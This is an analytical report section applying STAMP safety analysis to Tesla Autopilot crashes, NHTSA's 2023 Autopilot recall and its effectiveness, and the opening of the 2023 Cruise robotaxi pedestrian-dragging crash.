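An attentive driver would have had time to act. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 62 mph, or 91 feet per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would cover 136 feet before braking, and hard braking on a dry road (about 0.7 g) would stop the car in roughly another 183 feet. The total is about 320 feet, less than the 375 feet that remained. Steering back would have taken less room, and this driver had done so before.

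### A fault the driver knew about

The driver's family and a friend told investigators that Autopilot had steered left toward this gore many times. Four days before the crash, he texted the friend in Chinese that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators looked at 15 days of his morning commutes and found two incidents that seemed to match, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times, Autosteer moved the car left, he steered it back within two seconds, and the car detected his hands on the wheel.

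On the morning of the crash, a game was the active app on his work phone. In the last eleven and a half minutes, the phone used an average of 204 kilobytes of data a minute, close to the 200 that online play typically uses. Logs also show that the game was in use on each of the four previous mornings, including 19 March, while he was driving to work with Autopilot on. The logs do not show whether he was holding the phone when he crashed, and his wife said he never played while driving. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

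### Other controllers at the interchange

The NTSB concluded that the Mountain View crash probably happened because Autopilot steered the car into the gore due to the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation. It named the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor and found that the condition of the barrier had made his injuries worse.

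A crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses to slow a car gradually, covered the end of the barrier. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph and used up the cushion. The Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol responded to the Prius crash but did not tell Caltrans, the state transportation department, which handles repairs. Caltrans workers came across the damage eight days later, put out cones and a plastic barricade, and set no date for a replacement, partly because storms had put maintenance crews on 12-hour patrol shifts. Caltrans replaced the attenuator three days after the Tesla hit it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

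In STAMP terms, this is a case of missing feedback. Caltrans had the authority and means to restore the safeguard but relied on another agency to report that it was gone. Its own records already showed that the site was unusual. The attenuator had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other on a left exit in the district. Vehicles had damaged it at least 12 times since 2006, so human drivers evidently made mistakes there too.

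The NTSB also considered Apple's role as the driver's employer and the maker of his phone. Apple had no policy on employees using phones while driving, and the board recommended one. It also asked Apple and eight other manufacturers to make phones that automatically disable distracting functions in a moving vehicle. iPhones already had an optional setting that held back messages and calls during driving, but an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey found that only about one owner in five had set it to come on automatically.

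### Torque as a measure of attention

As in the Williston crash, the car monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel usually pulls it slightly to one side, with enough force for the car to detect but far too little to take over the steering. Tesla told the NTSB that the weight of a hand was often enough but that a very light touch might not register. The timer also restarted whenever the driver used the turn signal, the cruise control lever or a button on the wheel.

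The measurement can therefore be wrong in both directions. The software may detect no hands on the wheel when a driver is watching the road with a hand resting lightly on it, so the time the car records without detected torque is not exactly the time the driver's hands were off the wheel. The dangerous error, also seen in the Williston crash, is to treat a touch on the wheel as attention to the road.

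The feedback was also slow. At Mountain View, the car was following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph. In those conditions, the software allowed three minutes without torque on the steering wheel before it showed a message. A chime would follow 15 seconds later, and another 10 seconds after that. Five seconds later, the car would sound a continuous chime, turn on its hazard lights and stop in its lane.

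A car at 71 mph covers 104 feet every second. It travels about three and a half miles in three minutes, and just over four by the end of the whole warning sequence. At Mountain View, the last interval without detected torque was only about six seconds. The car covered about 560 feet in that time, rather than the 625 or so it would have covered at a steady 71 mph, because it was going more slowly for most of the way.

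The car detected no torque for 34.4 per cent of the time Autopilot was on during the trip. In the final Autopilot stretch of almost 19 minutes, it issued two visual alerts, one followed by a chime, but none in the last 15 minutes. In the last minute it detected no torque for about 26 seconds (43 per cent of that minute), or roughly half a mile of highway, but in separate intervals that were each too short to trigger a warning.

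The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe set much tighter limits. Its rules required lane-keeping systems to show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel and to add a sound after 30 seconds. Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its cars in Europe to meet these rules. Tesla therefore chose the three-minute interval on American roads, and the torque sensor did not force it to.

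Even the European timing would not have produced a warning in the last six seconds at Mountain View. The best argument for a short timer is that a driver prompted every 15 seconds would find it harder to settle into a game during the rest of the trip. There is some evidence for this in a NHTSA study, cited by the NTSB, in which drivers stayed more attentive when a prompt came two seconds after they disengaged than when it came after seven. The NTSB also cites NHTSA's finding that most crashes leave a driver less than three seconds to detect the danger and react. A timer longer than that cannot be relied on to warn drivers in time. Tesla's June 2018 update shortened the intervals but still allowed ten seconds at 90 mph.

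A car can also warn the driver when its software is having trouble. Autosteer lost its prediction of the lane nearly six seconds before the impact, but the car did not alert the driver, who urgently needed to know. Tesla's 2018 update added an immediate alert for drivers with no detected hands on the wheel when the lane lines looked unusual, but the NTSB could not say whether it would have prevented this crash.

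### Delray Beach

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers the Florida crash. The driver was on his daily route to work before dawn on US 441, which had two lanes each way and an earthen median. A truck leaving a farm's private driveway on his right slowed at the stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross in front of him at about 11 mph.

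The truck driver told investigators that he saw two vehicles coming and thought one of them had flickered its lights to let him through. He also said it was hard to judge their speed in the dark. The Tesla's headlights had not changed for at least 45 seconds, so any signal did not come from that car.

The Tesla's driver turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and turned on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no torque on the wheel in the last 7.7 seconds, so he had probably let go within about two seconds of turning on Autosteer. Neither he nor the car braked. The trailer sheared off the roof, and the car rolled on for about 1,680 feet.

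The Delray Beach driver had less time to react than the Williston driver, who could have seen the truck for more than ten seconds. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started across only after that. When that car passed, the Tesla was about 400 feet away, traveling at 69 mph. Under the assumptions used above for Mountain View, it would have needed roughly 380 feet to stop at that speed and about 265 feet at the 55 mph limit. A watchful driver at 69 mph might therefore have only just stopped in time, although he might also have slowed earlier when he saw the truck approach the stop sign.

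Better driver monitoring would have had little time to work, since Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds when the car struck the trailer. A limit on where drivers could use Autosteer would have applied before the driver turned it on. In the five miles of US 441 around the crash site, 34 side roads and driveways joined the highway and 17 crossovers cut through the median. Tesla described Autosteer as designed for roads without cross-traffic in the notice that drivers accepted before using it.

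The NTSB again gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It went further than it had at Williston in assigning responsibility to the manufacturer and the regulator. The contributing factors it listed included Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers had set such limits.

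### Modelling the driver

A control diagram that shows the driver as one box labelled "supervises the automation" can't explain why a man who had twice corrected the same steering error did nothing the third time. Thomas, the MIT researcher whose checklist for control appears above, developed a fuller model of the human controller with Megan France for use in STPA. It treats separately how a person chooses an action, what the person believes, and how those beliefs are updated. It divides the beliefs into three kinds: beliefs about the state of the process (what the system is doing now), its behaviour (what it can do and how it will respond), and the environment around it.

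In the NTSB's account, the driver's beliefs about how Autopilot behaved at that interchange were accurate, because he had complained about it to a friend. But he seems to have lacked an up-to-date belief about the car's present state, that it had reached the gore and was turning into it. He could have learned this from the road or from a light pull on the steering wheel, but he was probably looking at his phone and his hands were probably not on the wheel. His choice of action had also changed before the danger arose, since he had apparently decided that he could play a game during this part of the drive.

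In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, members of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, critique the board's report. They do not use STAMP, but they treat driver and car as one system. They object to "distraction" as a probable cause because, they argue, a person can only be distracted from something they are doing, and this driver had voluntarily moved his attention elsewhere, which the automation made possible. They prefer "inattention" because it leads an investigator to ask why he had stopped supervising.

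The point is sound, though the board had partly made it by naming overreliance and poor monitoring alongside the game. The choice of word affects the remedy. Calling the cause distraction makes locking the phone look like a fix, but if the cause is that supervising a mostly reliable machine gives people too little to do, a driver without a phone may find something else to do.

CIEHF also disputes the finding that the driver's familiarity with the car was not a factor. The board meant that he knew how to operate it. The institute replies that long experience with the car may have led him to trust it too much, and that each trip past the gore without a collision strengthened that misplaced trust. This explanation fits his commute as a whole better than it fits this junction, where he had good reason to distrust the car and said so. He may have trusted Autopilot in general but distrusted it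 at this junction, and then failed to notice that he had reached it.

This also weakens the institute's proposal for mandatory training, at least as a remedy for Mountain View. According to the driver's wife, someone had told him to keep his hands on the wheel, and he watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time. Autopilot had also steered him toward that gore before, so a course could hardly have taught him more about it. The CIEHF makes a more persuasive case about the car. It argues that because a Level 2 system relies on a human to watch the road, the system must be able to check that the human is doing so. If it can't, the CIEHF says, half of the system is missing and it should not run. The CIEHF concedes that attention is difficult to measure, and it found no published evidence that the camera-based systems from General Motors and Audi or the wheel sensors from Tesla and Nissan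 keep drivers watching the road in everyday use.

Monkhouse's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022), develops an STPA-based method to help designers find hazards when a person and a machine share the driving. It also provides a model of the vehicle's tasks and a pattern for arguing that the result is safe. The thesis does not investigate a crash. Monkhouse tested the method on features ranging from driver assistance to a highly automated vehicle, the last with engineers from the British company Oxbotica. She regards it as a proof of concept that needs trials in product development.

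Monkhouse starts with controllability. Car engineers have traditionally judged how serious a malfunction is partly by whether a typical driver could keep control when it happened. She argues that automation undermines human control as the main basis for reducing hazards, so engineers have to reconsider controllability for tasks that the driver and the automation share. In the Mountain View case, an engineer who had the records of 27 February and 19 March would have seen a steering error that the driver corrected within two seconds both times, and might reasonably have rated it as easy to control. That rating would have been right for a driver with his hands on the wheel, but the same error is harder to control when the automation works well enough that he is tempted to take them off.

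### Who decides where Autopilot may run

By February 2020, the other five carmakers had replied to the NTSB's recommendation on ODD limits by describing the steps they were taking. Tesla had not formally responded, but it had told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also said that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

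Tesla has a real argument for relying on the driver rather than on map-based limits. Level 2 by definition makes the driver responsible for watching the road, and the driver can see things that a map does not contain, such as a wet surface, a lane closure or a low sun. The drawbacks of map-based limits discussed for the Williston crash also support Tesla's position. An attentive driver would handle the hazard of the side roads at Delray Beach as in any other car.

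The NTSB answered that Tesla's approach depended entirely on the assumption that drivers would always be attentive and would know enough to choose the right roads. The board called the system "designed to fail" because its misuse was foreseeable. It also pointed out that Level 2 cars could already determine what kind of road they were on and whether it suited the system. The Williston investigation had shown that Tesla's own software already capped speed by type of road, so the company's objection cannot be to the car making such decisions at all.

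Tesla told investigators that drivers decide which environments are acceptable, but its manual told drivers not to use Autosteer on city streets, in construction zones or where there might be pedestrians. As at Williston, the driver had to enforce these constraints, despite being the controller with the least information about why they existed. The Delray Beach driver knew the road well but could not be expected to know how poorly the car's sensors and software would handle a trailer seen from the side.

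Restricting Autopilot by type of road would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because US-101 is a divided freeway with ramps, the type of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. Tests that the American Automobile Association ran on four makes of car in 2018 help explain why the crash happened there. Level 2 systems did best on open freeways but had trouble in moderate traffic and where lanes divide or merge, and most could not stay in their lane on curves. Tesla had also warned against using Autosteer where lane markings were faded or ambiguous, so the gore may have been outside the ODD even though the freeway was inside it. A driver doing 65 mph can't be expected to switch the system off for 600 feet of worn paint. To enforce a limit that fine, the software would have to detect that its estimate of the lane was poor, and warn the driver or slow down.

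### Misuse and design

The case against the Mountain View driver is strong. Tesla's manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features, and the car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel every time he switched it on. California law prohibited holding and operating a phone while driving. He knew this junction was dangerous. NHTSA defined misuse as knowingly and deliberately acting against a system's instructions, which fits his conduct if he was playing the game. The CIEHF writers, who are generally critical of the car's design, also say he neglected his responsibility.

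Research that the NTSB cites, going back to the 1990s, found that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails and become complacent when it works consistently. If most drivers will stop paying attention in these conditions, designers can predict it, even if it is called misuse. NHTSA had accepted this in guidance it published in 2016, which told manufacturers to account for foreseeable misuse. The guidance also warned that a system might pose an unreasonable risk if it let a driver hand over control without adequately allowing for the driver being distracted when they had to take over again.

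Tesla and the board therefore disagree about what a designer must do once it foresees that drivers will ignore instructions. Tesla's view is that a clear instruction and a reminder are enough, and the rest is the driver's choice. The board's view is that an instruction the designer knows many people will ignore is a weak control, and that the designer has to add a stronger one where one is available. Leveson's approach supports the board because its aim is to find what would have prevented the hazard. The driver may still have done something wrong, and a court could find him at fault even if a regulator also required a change to the car's design.

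There was almost no public data on how often drivers misused Autopilot. The NTSB criticised NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, which followed the Williston crash, for describing the steering-wheel warnings without testing whether they kept drivers engaged. It also faulted the investigation for not measuring how many drivers misused the system or assessing what might happen if they kept using it outside its ODD. NHTSA had declined to develop a way to verify ODD safeguards, and said it would act if it found a pattern of defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it relied on waiting for problems to occur, and recommended that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot again, with attention to foreseeable misuse.

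Tesla's cars held records that could show how drivers used Autopilot. When the NTSB asked the company for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, its legal counsel replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits" and that Tesla relied on engineering experience, complaints, social media and reviews of incidents. If that was accurate, Tesla was letting customers choose which roads to use Autopilot on without having analysed their choices.

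## The 2023 Autopilot recall: fixing driver monitoring by over-the-air update

NHTSA opened its second investigation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021, about a year and a half after the NTSB criticised the first one. The new investigation began with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and emergency vehicles stopped on the road, as in the Culver City crash. On 8 June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA22002), the stage that usually comes before a recall. By the time it closed the case on 25 April 2024, Tesla had recalled just over two million cars and issued the repair as a software update.

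The investigators examined the driver, the car's design and the company's choices together, and compared Autopilot with other carmakers' systems. They did not use STAMP, so the STAMP interpretations of their findings below are this report's own.

### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the fullest account of the evidence. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to 30 August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been on at the time or shortly before. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied event data recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras. The other 510 were reported over the following year under the Standing General Order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some.

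| Group | Jan 2018 to Aug 2022 | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
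| Other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its case on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. It set aside the other 489 without clearing Autopilot in all of them. Investigators could not tell what had happened in 131 of those crashes, four of which were fatal. Another 75 involved Full Self-Driving Beta, a Tesla Level 2 system that also works on city streets and was outside the scope of this investigation.

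### Hazards in plain view

The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people and injured at least 49. The true number of injuries is probably higher, because the agency's table gives injuries only for the first batch of crashes. For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in that batch, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact. It was visible for ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in 8.

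Under the assumptions used above for Mountain View, a car at 70 mph needs about 390 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 3.8 seconds at constant speed. With five seconds, a driver at that speed could therefore stop short of a stationary obstacle by braking alone. With three seconds, the driver would still hit it, but at about 41 mph. This is why NHTSA says an attentive driver had time to avoid or mitigate the frontal crashes.

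In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78 per cent did not steer or steered equally late. One of the agency's examples is a fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, much as a Tesla had at Williston seven years earlier. In another example, in North Carolina, a Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus.

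The most damaging finding for Tesla is that these drivers had met its requirements for staying engaged. In STAMP terms, the software's process model represented them as supervising when they were not, as it had at Williston. The pattern held across all versions of Tesla's hardware. Over a hundred crashes in which drivers responded late or not at all suggest a flaw in the control loop, rather than unusual behavior by individual drivers.

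However, drivers without Autopilot also run into things without braking, and NHTSA gives no comparable percentages for them. It also could not establish a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla does not learn of every crash. NHTSA's analysis supports the conclusion that Autopilot's monitoring did not keep these drivers attentive, but it does not show whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla maintains that its system makes driving safer. Even if that is true on average, a STAMP analyst would still count driver supervision as a safety constraint that nobody enforced.

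### Losing track of who is steering

Before the recall, a driver who turned the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left Autopilot's cruise control on. The car then kept its speed with nobody steering it. Of the 55 override crashes in the first batch, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's input cancelled Autosteer.

The hazard here is that the driver wrongly believes the car is steering, and the steady speed seems to confirm it. Thomas and France would class this mistaken process model as a belief about the system's state. A slowdown would have signaled to the driver that something had changed.

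NHTSA found that Autopilot responded unusually to manual steering. When its staff tried to steer a Tesla with Autopilot on, the wheel resisted and then Autosteer switched off. The other Level 2 systems it tested suspended lane-centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. A Tesla driver who nudged the wheel around a pothole had to turn Autosteer back on. The agency thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", since other carmakers used words such as "assist" or "team" that imply shared work.

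NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), described a mismatch between a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a permissive one for driving the car. It said this mismatch had opened a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is close to a STAMP finding because it traces a controller's wrong beliefs to the design that encouraged them.

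### What Tesla agreed to change

NHTSA began presenting its conclusions to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and the two met several times until 4 December. On 12 December, Tesla filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the agency of a defect. The report covers 2,031,220 Model S, X, 3 and Y cars with Autosteer, built up to 7 December 2023. Tesla described the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. It did not report the cause of the defect.

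Tesla also wrote that, while "not concurring with the agency's analysis", it had decided on a voluntary recall to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its own analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and each suited the organisation that made it. Tesla's statement is weak evidence of what its engineers believed, because a company facing lawsuits has good legal reasons not to concede that its design was at fault. But if Tesla really did not accept that, it had little reason to do more than the regulator would insist on.

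The repair had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out one by one:

- To reduce confusion about what was on, Tesla added an option to start Autosteer and cruise control together with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering cancels the cruise control too, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car became stricter about the driver's attention as it approached traffic controls such as lights and stop signs.
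- The car monitored the driver more closely in the moments after Autopilot came on. The Delray Beach driver had probably let go of the wheel within about two seconds.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. A driver got a strike when an alert escalated or when warnings came too often, and three strikes made a "strikeout", in which the car forced Autopilot off. The suspension followed three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera was available. On that description a driver could collect eight strikes and still not face a suspension.
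- In Models 3 and Y, the attention message became larger and moved higher on the centre screen, nearer the driver's line of sight.

The single-pull option directly addresses the override crashes, because the slowdown gives drivers the feedback they lacked. The one-week suspension is much stricter than the lockout Tesla introduced after Williston, which a driver could end by restarting the car. None of the recall's five parts specifically addressed crashes on slippery roads, the second-largest group.

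The recall also left drivers free to use Autosteer on roads it was not meant for. Tesla repeated in its report that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, apart from a separate version for city streets. The NTSB had asked Tesla to make the car restrict where the system could be used. Tesla instead made the car demand more of drivers in some of the places where they were not supposed to use it.

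That choice was an issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash on a surface street that killed a young woman and severely injured her boyfriend. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash*, the plaintiffs argued that drivers should not have been able to turn on Autopilot on that street. The driver had looked away to find a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $42 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed.

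In the Williston crash, the truck was missing from the software's process model. In the Benavides crash, the car had correctly recognised that it was running off the edge of the drivable space, but it neither alerted the driver nor braked. The warnings in the 2023 recall would not have fixed this, because they depend mostly on what the driver is doing and hardly at all on what the car detects ahead. Tesla retired the name "Autopilot" after the verdict, a change that NHTSA's criticism had not brought about.

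### Twenty crashes after the update

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, with no injuries or deaths. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental override, so all three types of crash from the original investigation had reappeared within four and a half months.

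Two weeks later, the agency explained its other concerns in a letter to Tesla. Staff at its vehicle test centre had covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. On cars Tesla had already sold, the single-pull option was off by default and the owner had to find it in a menu. A driver could also switch it off again, even while the car was moving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation and the length of time over which it sampled the driver's behaviour. The agency did not say in the letter whether this made the monitoring stricter or looser.

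NHTSA also asked about two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall. One aimed to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres ride up on a film of water, and the other concerned high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Both related to problems the agency had raised with Tesla before the recall. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not declared the updates as part of a recall, as it arguably should have if they fixed a safety defect. Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2024), thought the letter showed that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems, and said "Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy".

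However, the 20 crashes in updated cars are only limited evidence that the update failed, because even a fix that prevented half of the crashes would leave the other half. Monthly counts are not reliable evidence of an improvement either. Updated cars had four or five crashes a month, compared with roughly 17 a month in NHTSA's second batch, which contains 216 crashes of the same three types from about a year. But the count of 20 was preliminary, many cars did not yet have the update, and neither figure accounts for how far people drove with Autopilot on.

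The agency gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to answer, with penalties of up to $27,168 a day for each violation. The query's status is unconfirmed as of late 2026, two and a half years after it began, but it is probably still open. NHTSA normally publishes a summary when it closes an investigation, as it did with EA22002, and none is known for this query.

### The update as a control action

When Tesla sends an update, it acts as a controller of the fleet. The main advantage of this control action is its speed. NHTSA investigated for 26 months before it first met with Tesla to present its conclusions. Less than eight weeks after that meeting, new cars were receiving the revised software at the factory, and Tesla planned to start sending it to owners on or shortly after 12 December.

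Reaching the whole fleet took longer. In the first quarterly figures, which Tesla submitted on 1 May 2024, 1,821,966 cars had the repair, about 90 per cent of the total. By January 2026 the number was 2,007,492, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), which left about 23,700 cars without it. A recall that needed a workshop would struggle to match this, because it would depend on each owner bringing in the car. But the quarterly report only counts installations, so it does not show whether the repair was effective.

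Published STPA work on over-the-air updates mostly concerns security. *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) examines the in-vehicle system that handles remote diagnosis and software updates. It treats this system as a critical target for attackers, who could use it to put malicious software into a car or steal sensitive data. The recall update was genuine, and its hazards come instead from what it changed, what it left alone and who knew about it.

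STPA's four types of unsafe control action also apply to over-the-air updates. An update may not arrive, as when Tesla tried 13 times to send new software to the Mountain View driver's car. It may also arrive too late, or before the explanation does. Tesla planned to mail its letters to owners on 10 February 2024, two months after the first cars were due to get the software, so until then some drivers had only the car's own messages to tell them the rules had changed. An update's effect can also end too soon, because a driver can switch off the single-pull option or Tesla can later alter part of the repair.

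The remaining type is an update that creates a new hazard. With stricter monitoring, more inattentive drivers reach the end of the warning sequence, and at the time of the Mountain View crash that sequence ended with the car stopping in its lane. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stopped in traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its public reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether driver monitoring caused them.

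The risk of leaving drivers with an outdated process model is also the best defence of making the single-pull option voluntary. Owners were used to pulling the stalk once for cruise control and twice for Autosteer. If Tesla had changed the default on two million cars, some drivers would have pulled once for cruise control and turned on Autosteer as well. An optional setting avoids that mistake, but the original hazard remains for everyone who never turns the option on. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasoning and for weekly counts of how many cars had the option on.

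NHTSA was testing a software repair that Tesla had already begun to modify. In a recall of a mechanical part, the new part stays the same from month to month, and a test centre can compare it directly with the old one. For each Tesla crash, NHTSA had to ask which version of the software the car was running, because a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

NHTSA does not approve cars or software updates in advance. It did discuss Tesla's proposed changes before the recall, but the published documents do not explain why it accepted a repair that it doubted four months later. A plausible reason is that a voluntary recall put some improvement into most cars within months, whereas forcing a stronger one might have meant a long legal fight with a company that denied the defect. NHTSA could also reopen the matter later, and it did. Accepting the repair was reasonable for a regulator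 with few means of control, but it meant that the first real test of the repair took place on public roads.

### How anyone would know that a fix worked

Driver complaints sometimes give simple feedback on whether an update worked. The EV Report describes a separate NHTSA investigation into Teslas that lost power steering. Complaints fell after a software release that protected circuit-board components from excess voltage, and NHTSA closed the investigation. Drivers notice when their steering suddenly becomes heavy and may well complain, so a fall in complaints is meaningful.

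Drivers are unlikely to report weak monitoring as a fault when it lets them look away for a minute. Owners' complaints to the agency were the source for only 12 of the 467 crashes in EA22002, and Tesla found just nine possibly related warranty claims. Customers would have given almost no feedback whether or not the repair worked.

In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for better measures. The most useful was weekly mileage in three categories: Autopilot on with the repair installed, Autopilot on without it, and Autopilot off. Because the update spread gradually, analysts could compare cars with and without it in the same weeks, with the same weather and traffic. The comparison would still need care, because cars that got the update late may have had poor connections, older hardware, or owners who drove less, and any of these could affect how often they crashed.

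The agency also asked for counts of warnings, strikes, strikeouts and suspensions, which are harder to interpret. If strikes fall over several months, drivers may be watching the road more, or they may have learned what the sensors accept, as the Williston driver apparently did with the wheel. Telling these apart requires a measure that the warning system does not use, such as how late drivers brake for a hazard that has been visible for some time.

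NHTSA's earlier crash analysis provides a way to test the update without mileage data. In 54 per cent of the frontal crashes NHTSA could measure, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. If monitoring improves, those crashes should become rarer first, because an attentive driver can easily avoid them, and the remaining crashes should mostly involve hazards that appeared suddenly. Repeating the measurement on updated cars would show whether this had happened, but the nine frontal crashes NHTSA had by April 2024 were far too few. In a group that small, the share could easily fall from 54 to 30 per cent by chance.

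It would also help to have a prediction, made in advance, of how many crashes the repair would prevent. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had calculated this for each part of the repair, and it asked for the expected and actual reductions in crashes from the updates outside the recall. It also asked how Tesla had tested the changes with human participants and how many people the company employed in human factors, the study of how people use machines. In 2020, Tesla's lawyer told the NTSB that the company had no analysis of users' habits. If that was still true in 2023, Tesla designed the repair without studying the driver behaviour it was meant to change.

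Companies may instead judge past crashes by what newer software would have done. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining nine crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility in which Full Self-Driving did not alert the driver quickly enough. Tesla told regulators that newer over-the-air software would have prevented three of them (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). Engineers can partly check this claim by running the recorded camera data through the new software to see whether it detects the problem earlier, but they cannot test whether the driver would have responded to an earlier alert. When NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, it still needed to find out which cars had the updated system, which could run it, and how well it detected poor visibility and warned the driver.

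## The 2023 Cruise crash: why the robotaxi drove on with a pedestrian beneath it

Tesla's recall was meant to make drivers supervise Autopilot more closely, but a robotaxi has no driver. On the night of 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet beneath it as it drove on to get out of traffic. She survived with severe injuries.

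The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise from the car's recordings. Its analysis, which Cruise partly redacted, is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Philip Koopman drew safety lessons from the same material in two papers. Neither Exponent nor Koopman uses STAMP or CAST, and there does not seem to be a published CAST analysis of this crash, although an unlisted thesis or talk may exist. The closest work is Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026), a talk at MIT's March 2026 STAMP workshop. It covers driverless fleets in general and arranges the people and machines around them in layers, from the vehicle up to the regulators. The control loops below are therefore an interpretation of what Exponent and Koopman found.

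### Seventeen seconds on Fifth Street

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light at Market Street in the right-hand of two lanes, with a Nissan Sentra on its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off. A pedestrian then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The Nissan swerved left and then right as she tumbled over its hood to the roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

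The table compares events in the street with what the software registered. The figures are Exponent's, except for the speed in the first row, which Koopman read from one of Exponent's graphs for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | In the street | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph. | It has tracked her as a pedestrian for 30 seconds and soon predicts that she will cross its lane. |
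| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane. | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider that possibility. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph. | It predicts that neither will enter the robotaxi's path. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 ft ahead. | Tracking has become intermittent. |
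| −0.25 s | The robotaxi has reached 19.1 mph. | It detects occupied space ahead and commands braking and a steer to the right. |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. | It detects a collision and places it on the side of the car. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. | The anti-lock brakes activate. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second. | It does not accept this as a place to stay. |
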